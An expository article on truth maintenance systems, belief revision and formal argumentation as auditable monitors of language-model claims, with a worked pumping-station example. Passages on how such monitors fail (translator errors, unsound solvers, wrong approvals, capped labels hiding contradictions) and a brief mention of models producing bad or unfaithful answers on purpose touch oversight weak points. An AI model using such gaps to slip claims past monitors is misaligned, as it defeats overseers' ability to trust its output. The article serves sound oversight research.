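# Truth maintenance and formal argumentation as checks on what language models claim

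## What a symbolic check on a model's claims consists of

Truth maintenance and formal argumentation are methods from symbolic artificial intelligence, which works with explicit statements and rules instead of trained neural networks. A truth maintenance system records why a program accepts each statement and withdraws the statement when those reasons no longer hold. Jon Doyle's system, from 1979, labels each statement "in" or "out" according to its recorded reasons. An argumentation framework determines which conflicting assertions can be accepted together. Phan Minh Dung's theory of arguments and the attacks between them dates from 1995. In the 2020s, researchers began to apply these methods, along with related ones that use logic solvers, to the text that large language models produce. They want a monitor that examines a model's output and accepts it, flags it or passes it to a person.

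### The faults it has to catch

A claim here is an assertion in a language model's output that can be true or false. The simplest fault is a contradiction between two claims. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark of how models behave in their answers, counts a contradiction only if two passages concern the same object under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and both remain standing in the final answer. For example, an answer that first identifies an artifact as one type of bronze vessel and then gives another type as its final answer contains a contradiction, unless the first identification is retracted along the way with a phrase like "no, that was wrong".

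A model's answers can also contradict each other, which a reader who sees only one of them would miss. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports tests that gave frontier models of the time pairs of opposite comparison questions that could not both have the same answer. Models sometimes answered "no" to both and switched arguments to justify it. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures are difficult or impossible to detect without comparing a model's responses with one another. If so, a monitor must store a model's answers so that it can compare them.

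A model can also keep relying on a premise that somebody has withdrawn. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in long conversations, where a fluent reply rests on something the speakers gave up twenty turns earlier. *DeltaLogic* (2026) isolates the effect by making a small edit to the premises of a logic problem and asking again. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered 20 of 30 problems correctly before the edit and 14 after it. With so few problems and only one small model, the size of the drop means little, but the pattern of errors is more useful. Models coped better with a new premise that supported the conclusion than with the loss of an old one, and another small model, Phi-4-mini, sometimes changed answers that it should have kept. A good check therefore has to withdraw claims that have lost their support and leave the others unchanged.

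In a related study of real publications, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models, without web access, about 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said the article had not been retracted. Keeping a record of reasons within the conversation would not have helped, because such a record can only account for retractions that have been entered in it, and nobody had told the models about these.

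The remaining fault is a bad argument for a conclusion that may well be true. A reasoning trace is the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades reasoning step by step against a source text, 49.5% of the traces with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) suggests that such errors are often minor. Of the 24 traces it examines that contained an error but reached the right answer, eight had errors that were in exploratory branches or were repaired along the way, seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that made no difference to the conclusion. Only two had a substantive gap in the argument.

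A count of errors is a poor guide to whether an argument is sound, because one has to know which steps the conclusion depends on. A justification records this dependence as a link from the statements that support a claim to the claim itself.

### Translator and engine

Programs that follow such links, or that do logic, cannot work on English prose directly, so the systems for language models have two parts. A translator, usually itself a language model, turns sentences into formal statements and links. An engine, which is an ordinary deterministic program, then processes them. In some systems the engine follows links in a graph of justifications. In others it is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about logic, numbers and similar objects can all be true at once. Papers also call the translator an interpreter or an autoformalizer. The formula or graph entry it produces for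 a sentence is called a formalization.

The sentence "Only licensed staff may open the valve" can be correctly formalized as "for every x, if x may open the valve, then x is licensed." A careless translator might reverse the condition and write "for every x, if x is licensed, then x may open the valve." If Dana is licensed, the correct formula does not imply that Dana may open the valve, but the reversed one does, and the engine will produce a valid proof from it.

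Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, list common mistakes of this sort: wrong quantifiers ("some" for "all"), lost or inverted negations, misused connectives, missing premises, and clauses that the source text does not support. They conclude that handing the logic to a solver moves the problem of incorrect reasoning to the translation instead of eliminating it.

A proof of correctness can cover the engine. He and colleagues, for example, prove that their engine accepts a reply exactly when every record in the reply's chain of support is still in good standing. The theorem is about the recorded map, so if the translator left out a link, the verdict may be wrong even though the theorem is true. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) calls the two properties involved formal safety and semantic faithfulness. Formal safety follows from the structure of the system and holds whichever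 language model does the translating. Semantic faithfulness is the match between the formal statement and the sentence, and it varies with the model, so it has to be measured.

No theorem can guarantee that the translator renders English faithfully in logic. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) give the basic reason in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*. Nothing in a formula determines that the symbol Cube means "is a cube" and not "is a room", and replacing every name with an arbitrary letter leaves the formula logically the same. Faithfulness is thus a relation between a formula, a glossary for its symbols and an English sentence, and the sentence is not a formal object. A sentence may also have more than one right formalization, because it may be ambiguous or leave open how much detail the formula should carry.

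Researchers can collect evidence that a formula is a faithful translation of a statement. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) have a model formalize a statement, translate the formula back into English and formalize that English again. A solver then compares the two formulas. Agreement counts in favor of the translation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Clark and Katz point out, translating back into English can preserve a systematic error made in the first formalization.

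Clark and Katz's own tool comes closer to a proof. It derives possible readings of the sentence from a hand-built grammar of English, without a language model, and a solver then checks whether the proposed formula is equivalent to one of them. The resulting certificate still depends on the assumption, which they state openly, that the sentence really admits every reading the grammar yields. The tool also abstains when the grammar can't handle the sentence or the conversion to logic fails. But other people can inspect a fixed grammar, and it seems to merit more trust than a check by another language model.

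This division of labor predates language models. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, describes early truth maintenance systems as services that ran beside a separate reasoning program. The reasoner sent the service each new statement with its justifications to store. Shapiro notes that no logical principle connected a statement to its justifications in such a service, so it had to accept them unchecked. The reasoner was then a program with explicit inference rules. Now it is a language model reading prose, and accepting its justifications unchecked requires more trust.

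### Consistency, entailment and truth

A set of statements is consistent if all of them can be true together. A set entails another statement if that statement is true whenever all members of the set are. A set S therefore entails a statement P exactly when S together with "not P" is inconsistent. To test whether premises entail a claim, a solver adds the claim's negation to the premises and searches for a situation in which all of these statements are true. If no such situation exists, the premises entail the claim.

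*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) checks written reasoning by sorting each new step according to whether the established statements entail it, contradict it, or do neither. Suppose the established statements are that everyone on the night shift holds a license and that Dana works the night shift. They entail "Dana holds a license", contradict "Dana holds no license", and are consistent with "Dana has worked here for ten years" but do not entail it. A lot of ordinary prose probably falls into this third group, where an engine can only flag the need for another premise or leave the claim undecided.

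In classical logic, an inconsistent S entails every claim, because S plus "not P" is then inconsistent for any P. An engine that tested entailment without first testing consistency would therefore approve any claim once two premises contradicted each other.

Neither notion amounts to truth. Consider two sentences:

- Paris is the capital of Spain.
- Spain lies in South America.

The pair is consistent, since neither sentence rules out the other, but both are false. Together they also entail a third falsehood, that Paris is the capital of a South American country. An engine with no other information would detect no contradiction. Shapiro makes the general point that no knowledge-based system can guarantee that any assertion in it is true. Feng and colleagues note that an argument may need a premise, such as "the sky is purple", that nobody should accept.

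When statements are inconsistent, at least one of them must be false, but the inconsistency does not show which. Shapiro calls the candidates "possible culprits" and finds it much less clear how to choose among them than how to list them. One system in Shapiro's overview simply shows the list to the user.

Entailment is also monotonic, meaning that if some premises entail a conclusion, adding more premises never undoes it. Everyday reasoning lacks this property. A traveler who finds the 8:15 on the timetable and sees no cancellation notice concludes that the train will run. If a notice then goes up, the traveler has to drop that conclusion, even though the timetable hasn't changed. Reasoning whose conclusions new information can overturn is called defeasible. Shapiro writes the rules behind it in a general form: if certain statements are in the knowledge base and certain others are not, add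 the conclusion.

A conclusion can lose its support in two ways. Someone may withdraw one of its reasons, which can happen in any logic, or an exception may turn up, which overturns only defeasible conclusions. To handle exceptions, the record has to include the statements whose absence the conclusion relied on. Dung's frameworks represent an exception as an attack on an argument and define extensions, which are sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together.

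### What makes a monitor auditable

A monitor is auditable if someone who did not run it can recheck its decisions. This first requires a stored record, which should contain the original sentences, their formalizations, the justifications, the verdict and the assumptions, which are statements the system accepted without deriving them and may later withdraw. The record should also contain the glossary, which lists what each symbol stands for. The argument of Brunello and colleagues implies that an auditor without a glossary could confirm that the logic is right but not know what it is about.

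Others must be able to reproduce the verdict. Rerunning the whole system does not reliably do this, because a language model may translate the same sentence differently the second time. An, Bayless and colleagues ran every benchmark item three times for this reason in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper on Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service. An auditor should instead rerun only the engine on the stored formalization. When the Amazon service finds an answer valid, it also returns the relevant rules, so that a separate theorem prover can confirm the result.

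Even then the auditor may be repeating a solver's mistake. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found soundness defects in five solvers, among them z3, which both FOL-Proof and VeriCoT use. Philipp locates the danger in "unsatisfiable" answers, which are the ones that establish an entailment. A solver that answers "satisfiable" can produce a situation in which all the formulas hold, and anyone can check it. An "unsatisfiable" answer comes with nothing to check unless the solver also writes a certificate, which is a proof in steps small enough for a simple, separately verified program to check. Several solvers can already do this, but according to *Sundance* (2026), a paper on a solver for program verification, users rarely check the certificates. A certificate also covers only the step from formulas to verdict, and Philipp notes that no proof can rule out a wrong specification.

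Last, a symbolic check requires knowing both how often the monitor approves bad claims and how often it holds up good ones. Either rate means little without the other, as the Amazon figures show. In one configuration, the service made 1,689 decisions and wrongly approved 10 answers. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of wrong approvals among all decisions, which comes to 99.4%. But in the same test the service approved only 169 of the 1,131 valid answers it received, or 14.9%. A monitor that approved nothing would score 100% on soundness, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure "rewards abstention". They treat a withheld approval mostly as a deferral, which sends the answer back for revision or on to a person, and this is a fair defense if someone has time to handle the deferrals.

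Ten wrong approvals are 0.6% of all decisions but 1.8% of the 558 decisions on answers that should have failed. An operator who expects mostly good answers may care about the 0.6% figure, but anyone worried about a model that produces bad answers often, or on purpose, needs the 1.8% figure.

It also helps to know which part of the system causes errors. He and colleagues test their verifier once with structured updates supplied by the benchmark and once with updates that a language model extracts from raw text. If the results differ, that suggests the language model made errors in translating the text.

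### The pump example

A small example shows most of these difficulties. A language model drafts the March report for a pumping station from a log, a power meter and an invoice. The model's claims and the assumptions behind them are as follows.

| Label | Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The March log is accurate. | assumption |
| B | The power meter is accurate. | assumption |
| C | Pump 2 ran all March. | A |
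| D | Pump 2 drew no power on 9 March. | B |
| E | The March output figure is right. | C, or separately F |
| F | The invoice is accurate. | assumption |

C and D conflict, given that a running pump draws power. E has two justifications, one from C and one from F, and either alone would be enough.

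## Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979)

Doyle's program was the first truth maintenance system that could work with any subject matter, according to Mason's NASA primer, *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (1992). Like the other early systems Shapiro describes, it stores justifications that it receives from a separate reasoning program, the problem solver. It uses these to work out which statements currently have support, so that the problem solver can check whether it may still use a given statement.

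The maintenance system keeps a node for each statement but has no access to what the statement means. "The log is accurate" and "The log is wrong" are unrelated nodes until the problem solver links them, and Mason points out that a program can accept both.

### Labels and justifications

The system labels each node IN if it has a working justification and OUT if it has none. OUT is weaker than "false", since a statement and its negation are both OUT when nobody has given a reason for either.

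The usual kind of justification, the support-list justification, consists of an in-list, an out-list and a consequent, which is the node it supports. It is valid when every node in the in-list is IN and every node in the out-list is OUT. If both lists are empty, the justification is always valid and its consequent is a premise. A node whose justification has a non-empty out-list is an assumption, because it holds only as long as the nodes in that list are OUT. The justification for the traveler's belief that the 8:15 will run would have the cancellation notice in its out-list.

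The pump example looks like this in Doyle's format:

| Node | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| A: The March log is accurate. | empty | not-A |
| B: The power meter is accurate. | empty | not-B |
| F: The invoice is accurate. | empty | not-F |
| C: Pump 2 ran all March. | A | empty |
| D: Pump 2 drew no power on 9 March. | B | empty |
| E: The March output figure is right. | C | empty |
| E, second justification | F | empty |

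The node not-A stands for "The March log is wrong", and not-B and not-F are likewise the negations of B and F. These three nodes have no justifications, so they are OUT. That makes A, B and F IN, which in turn makes C, D and E IN.

If a node needed only a valid justification to be IN, two claims could keep each other IN without any other support. Suppose the language model also writes that pump 2 must have run all March because the output figure is right. C now has a justification from E, and E has one from C. If the log and the invoice both turn out to be unreliable, C and E could still stay IN. Doyle's system therefore requires well-founded support, which means that the IN nodes can be ordered so that each has a valid justification whose in-list contains only earlier nodes. Neither C nor E can come first, so both go OUT.

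A labeling is legal if the consequent of every valid justification is IN and every IN node has well-founded support. Doyle (1992) states these conditions formally in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*.

### How the labels change

Doyle described the relabeling procedure informally. Beck (2017) gives pseudocode for it in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*. The following steps summarize what the pseudocode does when a new justification arrives.

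1. Store the justification. If its consequent is already IN, stop. If the justification is invalid, note which node blocks it and stop.
2. Otherwise, mark the consequent as "unknown", along with every node whose current label depends on it, directly or through other nodes.
3. Label an unknown node IN if one of its justifications is valid given the labels already settled, and OUT if something blocks all of them. Each new label may settle others, so continue with the nodes that depend on it.
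4. If some nodes are still unknown, pick one. Look for a justification whose in-list is entirely IN and whose out-list contains no IN node, counting unknown nodes there as OUT. If there is one, label the node IN, and otherwise OUT. If another label already depends on this node being OUT, reset the nodes involved and try again.

Suppose an engineer discovers that somebody copied the March log from February. The problem solver adds not-A as a premise, and not-A goes IN. The only justification for A has not-A in its out-list, so A goes OUT, and C goes OUT with it. E loses its justification from C but still has the one from the invoice, so it stays IN, and D does not change. This is the selective withdrawal that small language models sometimes failed at in *DeltaLogic*.

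The result depends on how the translator entered the support for E. The sentence "The log and the invoice support the output figure" could mean that either document is enough, or that the figure needs both. The first reading gives two justifications, as in the table. The second gives one justification with both C and F in its in-list, so E would go OUT along with C. The relabeling would be correct in both cases.

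### Contradictions and the choice of a culprit

The steps above never detect that C and D conflict. With the original entries, both are IN and the labeling is legal. Doyle (1983) switched to "reason maintenance" as "a less deceptive name", and Doyle later complained that many discussions wrongly credit the system with keeping beliefs consistent. *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey by Almeida and Casals (2026), still introduces the system as a way of maintaining consistency.

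The system acts on a conflict only after the problem solver reports it. The problem solver does this by creating a contradiction node, here called X, with C and D in its in-list. X immediately becomes IN, which starts a second procedure, dependency-directed backtracking.

The backtracker follows the justifications from X back to C and D, and from there to the assumptions A and B. It never reaches F, because the argument for X does not use the invoice. A program that undid its most recent assumption might have dropped the invoice needlessly. The backtracker then records A and B together as a nogood, a set of assumptions known to lead to a contradiction, and picks one of them as the culprit.

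If the system picks A, it turns A OUT by giving not-A a new justification whose in-list contains B and the nogood. This justification means that the log is wrong because the meter is accurate and the two cannot both be right. If the system picks B instead, it records that the meter is wrong because the log is accurate.

| Node | Culprit A | Culprit B |
|---|---|---|
| A: log accurate | OUT | IN |
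| B: meter accurate | IN | OUT |
| C: pump ran all March | OUT | IN |
| D: no power on 9 March | IN | OUT |
| E: output figure right | IN | IN |
| X: contradiction | OUT | OUT |

Each outcome is legal once the backtracker has added its justification. Mason calls the choice of culprit arbitrary. Doyle describes one restriction, which narrows the candidates when some assumptions depend on others, but A and B are independent. Even where the restriction applies, it is based on the structure of the argument, not on whether the log is more reliable than the meter. The backtracker removes the contradiction without adding any evidence about the pump.

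The justification that the backtracker writes lets the system restore withdrawn beliefs automatically. With A as the culprit, not-A depends on B. If a technician later finds that the meter was disconnected on 9 March, B goes OUT, not-A loses its support, and A and C come back IN.

The same justification could mislead an auditor, though, because it looks like any other entry in the record even though no document or person ever gave a reason to think the log was wrong. Beck leaves backtracking out of the formalization because labelings that are legal with the added justifications may not be legal without them. The pump example is such a case, since the only legal labeling before the backtracker adds anything has A, B and X all IN. An auditable monitor would need to mark which entries the backtracker added, and it would probably be better to let a person choose the culprit.

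The backtracker cannot correct some errors. Doyle explains that it never removes a premise or a justification, and that it leaves a contradiction in place if the contradiction depends on no assumptions. C and D conflict only because a running pump draws power through the meter. If the problem solver stored that claim as a premise, or left it implicit in the justification for X, the backtracker could never retract it to allow for the possibility that pump 2 ran on a diesel generator that day. Sorting statements into premises and assumptions determines in advance which ones the system can retract, and when the input is a language model's prose, the translator does that sorting.

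Doyle's system also holds only one labeling at a time, so comparing the two culprits requires running the procedure twice. Johan de Kleer's 1986 assumption-based system avoids this by keeping several sets of assumptions at once.

### When there is no legal labeling, or more than one

Some sets of justifications have no legal labeling. One example is a node x whose only justification has an empty in-list and x itself in the out-list. If x is OUT, the justification is valid, so x has to be IN. If x is IN, the justification is invalid, so x has to be OUT. Beck shows that Doyle's procedure labels x IN and records x as its own support instead of reporting a failure.

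Nobody would write that justification on purpose, but longer loops are easier to miss. For example, the pumping station might have three rules of thumb: accept the log unless the meter is acceptable, accept the meter unless the invoice is acceptable, and accept the invoice unless the log is acceptable. If the log is IN, the invoice is OUT, so the meter is IN, so the log must be OUT. Starting with the log OUT leads back to IN in the same way. Mason gives a three-node loop of this form as a case where the algorithm never finishes. The problem arises in loops that pass through an odd number of out-lists.

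An even number can instead allow two legal labelings. Mason's main example has this problem, apparently by accident. A program assumes that Opus, a bird, can fly, and concludes that Opus survives a push into the Grand Canyon. The program is then told that Opus is a penguin. The primer shows "Opus flies" going OUT, along with the conclusion that Opus survives. But in the final table, "Opus flies" and "Opus does not fly" each have the other in their out-list, so it would be just as legal to leave "Opus flies" IN. Doyle says that the procedure tries to change as few labels as possible, which here would favor leaving it IN. An earlier version of the penguin rule in the same primer has no exception, which removes a single entry from an out-list, and with that version "Opus flies" has to go OUT.

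Logic programming, which computes answers from if-then rules, has the same structure. A justification for c with a and b in its in-list and d in its out-list corresponds to the rule "c if a and b and not d", where "not d" means that nothing establishes d. Beck cites Charles Elkan's 1990 theorem that the legal labelings of a set of justifications are exactly the answer sets of the corresponding program. Answer sets are the program's solutions, and answer set programming, a branch of logic programming, has its own solvers for finding them. Doyle's procedure does not always find them, as the odd loops show.

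Elkan also proved that deciding whether a legal labeling exists is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed labeling, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even when the program starts from a legal labeling and only one justification is added. The difficulty comes from the out-lists. Without them, according to Doyle, an update takes time at worst cubic in the number of nodes, and typically much less. With them, the typical system may need exponential time.

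If the record includes the labels the monitor used, an auditor can check directly that they are legal, without any search. Where several labelings are legal, recomputing the labels from the stored justifications may produce different ones, even if nothing went wrong. The order in which the procedure visits nodes can affect the result, and Beck recommends shuffling that order to avoid endless loops.

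### The AGM theory of belief revision

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, the field of belief revision grew out of two converging traditions, and Doyle's system was important in the one from computer science. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the theory that came to dominate the field, known as AGM after their initials. It starts from postulates that any rational change of belief should satisfy and, unlike Doyle's system, doesn't store the reasons for beliefs.

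AGM represents a state of belief as a set K of sentences that contains everything it entails. Applied to the pump report, K would contain C and E, but nothing in K would indicate that C rests on A or that E has a second source of support. The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, K + α, adds the sentence α and whatever then follows, even if the result is inconsistent.
- Contraction, K − α, removes α and enough other sentences that α no longer follows.
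- Revision, K * α, adds α while keeping the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction and expansion: K * α = (K − ¬α) + α. To revise K by α, one first removes "not α" and then adds α.

The postulates for revision include consistency, which requires K * α to be consistent whenever α is; vacuity, which requires that nothing in K be lost if α does not conflict with K; and success, which requires that α always be in K * α. The best-known disputed postulate, recovery, concerns contraction and requires that removing α and then adding it back restore all of K. Almeida and Casals report many counterexamples to recovery and no widely accepted weaker replacement.

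These postulates do not determine which sentence to give up. If K has to stop entailing "A and B", one can keep A or keep B, and neither option preserves strictly more than the other. AGM therefore needs a further input, such as an entrenchment ordering, which ranks sentences by how reluctantly one would give them up. If the log entry ranks above the meter reading, one gives up the meter reading. An auditor can inspect such a ranking, which makes it better than an arbitrary choice, but Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers little guidance on where to get one.

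The success postulate is a bigger problem for a monitor. Revision has to accept whichever arrives second, the meter reading D or the log entry C, and drop the other. If a language model contradicted itself, the monitor would always keep the later claim. Variants of the theory called non-prioritized revision allow new information to be rejected, but they need some way to judge how credible it is.

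Gärdenfors thought that systems like Doyle's kept unnecessary records. He argued in 1990 that tracking reasons is demanding, that people rarely withdraw a justification anyway, and that ranking beliefs by entrenchment can sometimes reveal the reasons. In his example, someone believes that it is raining, that Oscar wears his hat if it rains, and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If they give up the belief that it is raining, whether they also give up the belief that Oscar is wearing his hat depends on how two compound sentences rank: "it is raining or Oscar is not wearing his hat" and "it is raining or Oscar is wearing his hat". If the first ranks higher, they give up the belief about the hat too, so the rain is in effect their reason for believing that Oscar is wearing it.

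Gärdenfors acknowledges that reasons recovered in this way can run in a circle, with each belief a reason for the next. Doyle replies that the argument about resources doesn't favor the ranking. If the ranking really encodes all the reasons, then every new inference changes it, and keeping it up to date should take roughly as many resources as storing the reasons. Doyle adds that a new inference is simpler to enter as a reason. In the pump example, "C rests on A" is much easier to write down than a ranking of "A or not C" against "A or C".

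Gilbert Harman and Gärdenfors also objected that people rarely remember why they believe things, and often go on believing them after the evidence has been discredited. Even if they are right about people, that is no reason to build a monitor the same way. Harman went further and defended keeping a belief until there is a specific reason to drop it. Doyle shows that the maintenance system can imitate this policy by giving every accepted node an extra justification, with an empty in-list and "somebody has directly challenged this" in the out-list. In the pump example, C would then stay accepted even after the log was found to be a copy from February, until somebody challenged C itself. A monitor meant to catch claims that have lost their support would have to leave out these extra justifications.

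The two traditions have since moved closer together. Much later work in the AGM tradition replaces the infinite set K with a belief base, a finite list of explicit statements. One method, kernel contraction, finds every minimal subset of the base that entails the unwanted statement and gives up at least one member of each. If the links in the pump example are held fixed, the kernels for E are {A} and {F}, so removing E means giving up both the log and the invoice. The contradiction has a single kernel, {A, B}, so giving up either A or B is enough to remove it.

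Almeida and Casals describe how a system like Doyle's could do this. It would trace every recorded derivation of the statement, collect the assumptions behind each, and discard any set that contains a smaller one. It would find all the kernels only if all the relevant links had been recorded. They also point out that a justification links statements but doesn't indicate which to give up, so that preference has to come from users, data or rules of thumb.

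The survey proposes using AGM as the specification and the older systems as the implementation, which it calls "a design hypothesis, not a claim of field-wide convergence." Working systems that combine the two are still relatively rare. The survey's examples include Tweety, a general software library, and tools for repairing ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a domain. Nobody has systematically compared the older methods with modern solvers on speed or on how well they satisfy the AGM postulates.

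## De Kleer's assumption-based system (1986)

Doyle's system keeps one set of beliefs at a time, so whenever two of them conflict, it has to pick an assumption to retract. Johan de Kleer worked on programs that troubleshoot electronic circuits, where choosing early is a mistake. Such a program assumes that every component works, predicts what the instruments should show, and compares the predictions with measurements. If a component is broken, some predictions conflict, and those conflicts are the best evidence of where the fault is. The program needs to keep the conflicting predictions side by side and track which assumptions each one rests on.

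De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, lists several ways Doyle's design hinders this. For example, the only direct way to make Doyle's system change an assumption is to report a contradiction, which then stays in the record permanently. De Kleer's system stores each statement with the sets of assumptions that would be enough to support it. It leaves open which assumptions to accept, so it has no current set of beliefs. Almeida and Casals note that most systems of that period ran only on toy examples, and name GDE, a diagnostic program that used de Kleer's design, as one of the exceptions.

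### Environments, labels and nogoods

An environment is a set of assumptions. A statement holds in an environment if it follows from those assumptions through the recorded justifications. In the pump example, C ("Pump 2 ran all March") holds in {A}, the environment that contains only the assumption that the log is accurate. It also holds in any larger environment that includes A. As in Doyle's system, an environment that leads to a contradiction is a nogood. A context is a consistent environment together with everything that follows from it. The context of {B, F} therefore contains the assumptions about the meter and the invoice, plus D and E.

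The label of a statement is the list of environments that the system stores with it. A correct label has four properties:

- It is consistent: none of its environments is a nogood.
- It is sound: the statement holds in each of its environments.
- It is complete: every consistent environment in which the statement holds includes all the members of at least one environment in the label.
- It is minimal: no environment in the label contains another.

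The system can determine whether a statement holds under a given consistent set of assumptions just by checking whether the statement's label includes a subset of that set. An empty label means no consistent set of assumptions supports the statement.

The basic system has no out-lists. The conclusion that the 8:15 will run would rest on an explicit assumption, "nobody has cancelled the train", and a cancellation notice would form a nogood with that assumption. Without out-lists, the odd loops that cause problems in Doyle's procedure cannot arise, and a given set of assumptions and justifications has exactly one correct set of labels, regardless of the order in which the entries arrived. An auditor who recomputes the labels should therefore get the same ones.

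### How the system computes a label

When a new justification arrives, the system updates the label of its consequent as follows.

1. Pick one environment from the label of each antecedent, which is a statement the justification relies on, and merge them into one set. Do this for every possible combination.
2. Add these sets to the environments already in the consequent's label.
3. Delete any set that contains a nogood, and any set that contains another set in the label.
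4. If the label has changed, update the statements that depend on it in the same way. If the consequent is the contradiction node, record its sets as nogoods instead, and delete every environment that contains one from all the other labels.

Two more claims in the pump report show the effect of the deletions. G is "Pump 2 delivered 90 cubic meters per hour of running", which depends on both C and E. H is "Pump 2 averaged 40 kilowatts while running", which depends on the running time from C and the meter's energy reading.

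| Claim | Rests on | Label at first | Label after the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: pump ran all March | A | {A} | {A} |
| D: no power on 9 March | B | {B} | {B} |
| E: output figure right | C, or separately F | {A}, {F} | {A}, {F} |
| G: output per hour | C and E | {A} | {A} |
| H: average power | C and B | {A, B} | empty |

For G, the system merges {A} from C with each of E's environments, which gives {A} and {A, F}. It deletes {A, F} because that set contains {A}, so the log is enough to support G without the invoice.

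The problem solver then reports that C and D conflict. Merging their labels gives {A, B}, which becomes a nogood, and only H loses an environment. C and D keep their labels even though they contradict each other. E is still supported whichever of A and B is wrong, because it still has {F}. H has no support in either case. In Doyle's system H would also go OUT, but that single labeling would not show that H would be OUT even if the other assumption had been retracted instead.

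Circular arguments need no special check. If the language model also infers C from E, as in the earlier loop, C's label becomes {A}, {F}, and passing these environments back to E adds nothing new. But this dubious inference also makes the invoice support C, which conflicts with the meter reading, so {B, F} becomes a nogood as well.

Removing such an inference afterwards takes a lot of computation, because the system would have to withdraw any nogoods that came from it, restore more specific ones that they had replaced, and potentially recheck every label. De Kleer recommends adding a separate assumption to any justification that somebody might withdraw. For example, if P is the assumption that pump 2 draws its power through the meter, the nogood becomes {A, B, P}, so A and B can both hold if the pump runs on the diesel generator instead. Almost all links that a language model supplies are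 open to doubt in this way, which is a reason to give each one its own assumption.

### What an auditor can do with the labels

Labels let an auditor see whether a dispute matters before trying to settle it. An auditor who only needs the output figure can rely on the invoice and ignore the disagreement between the log and the meter. An auditor who needs the running time has to investigate the log, because C has no other support. Doyle's record contains the same justifications, but a reader would have to trace every chain back to its start to work this out by hand.

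Friedman, Rye and colleagues built a tool of this kind for intelligence analysts, described in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020). In their fictional example, a cargo ship's transponder signal, a shipping news report and a Twitter post all indicate that the ship was in the United States. The analyst can switch off a source and see what remains. If the analyst switches off data that the ship reported about itself, the conclusion still stands. If the analyst also switches off named entity recognition, the step that picks out names in text, the conclusion loses all support, because both written sources went through that step.

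The environments in this tool include processing steps and software agents as well as sources. The same approach would help a monitor of language models, which could list the translator as an assumption in every environment that depends on its work. The monitor would then show that a claim supported by three documents also depends on one model having read all three correctly.

Friedman and colleagues assume that every agent logs its actions correctly and in enough detail, and warn that the tool's results could otherwise be misleading. Separate environments can also look more independent than they are. If the supplier copied the invoice figures from the pump log, {A} and {F} come from one source, but E's label would not show this unless somebody had recorded the link.

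### The cost of keeping every environment

With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible environments, or 1,048,576 when n is 20. A minimal label can contain only some of them, but it can still be very long. For example, if each of twenty sensors has its own assumption that it is working, any ten of those assumptions support the claim "at least ten of the twenty sensors are working". No set of ten contains another, so the claim's label has 184,756 environments, the most a minimal label can hold with 20 assumptions.

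Less contrived claims can also have many environments. DeCoste and Collins (1991), in *CATMS*, trace the growth to the merging step, which combines every environment of one antecedent with every environment of the others. A monthly summary that needs ten figures, each with two alternative sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments.

Temple University's lecture notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems* describe 2ⁿ environments as too many to work with except in trivial cases, but De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions. The system never lists all the environments, and a small nogood rules out many at once. For example, {A, B} alone eliminates a quarter of them. This helps most when many small sets of assumptions conflict, as they often do in search problems. A well-sourced report with few contradictions would benefit much less, and every alternative source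 makes its labels longer.

The simplest way to limit the growth is to cap it. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) allows at most 64 assumptions and 64 environments per label in a system that checks changes AI agents propose to computing infrastructure. Another option is to rank environments, for example by probability, and keep only the highest-ranked. Both methods give up completeness, so a claim may look unsupported when it isn't. That is usually the safer error for a monitor, but nogoods come from merging labels, so a missing environment can also hide a contradiction.

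De Kleer suggests computing a label only when somebody asks for it. The contradiction node's label is an exception, because the system would miss conflicts if it didn't keep that label up to date.

DeCoste and Collins compress labels instead. Suppose the record also contains two assumptions, that the operator is honest and that the clock is right, which together imply A. A full label for C would list both {A} and {operator, clock}. The compressed label lists only {A}, and when someone asks about the operator and the clock, the system first derives A from them. This shifts some of the work from building labels to answering questions. An auditor who reads only the stored label would therefore not see everything that C could rest on.

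### The AutoResearch claim ledger

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, first posted July 2026) applies a simpler version of these ideas to AI agents that run experiments and write papers. It is meant to catch manuscript sentences that still rely on an old result after somebody has corrected the code or data behind it. Its ledger records experimental runs, evidence, claims, decisions and the manuscript sentences that express each claim.

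Each claim has one or more sufficient sets of evidence. A claim is "live" if all the evidence in at least one set is still valid and so is anything that every set requires. The ledger has no links from one claim to another, so in the pump example E's sets would list the log and the invoice directly. Kumar and colleagues show how these parts correspond to both kinds of truth maintenance.

| Claim ledger | Doyle's system | De Kleer's system |
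|---|---|---|
| Piece of evidence | premise or assumption | assumption |
| Sufficient set | in-list of one justification | environment |
| All of a claim's sufficient sets | the claim's justifications | the claim's label |
| Rejecting evidence | retract the assumption and relabel | leave the assumption out of the context |
| Claim is live | node is IN | the context includes an environment from the label |

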